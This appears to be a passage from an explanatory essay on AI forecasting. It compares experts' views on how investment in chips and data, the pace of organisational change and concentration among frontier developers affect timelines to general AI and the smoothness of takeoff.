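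Other bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does. In the 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a prediction about AI's impact, so it doesn't contradict Patel's forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030.

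### How much depends on investment

Kokotajlo's view implies that AI could keep improving even if companies stopped buying chips. But if Erdil is right about the limits of software, progress depends more on whether investors keep paying for chips and data. A fall in investment would then delay general AI, and progress would probably slow first on the capabilities with the fewest customers.

Investment is also weak evidence of who is right. Sarma and colleagues note that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expected large returns. But companies that invest heavily have reason to promise rapid progress, and may spend partly because they fear losing to a rival. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading general-purpose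 model, and judges that just two are getting results worth the money. If those two neglect an ability, customers may have no other leading model to turn to.

In 2021, Christiano expected the world to be spending trillions on AI by the time AI was seriously automating its own development. His case for a smooth takeoff depended on most of that money being spent beforehand. Anthropic says Claude already leads more than a quarter of its research, and the $300 billion figure is well below a trillion, though it is a little old and covers only a few companies. If total spending is still below what Christiano expected, investment has more room to jump after AI research speeds up than he assumed.
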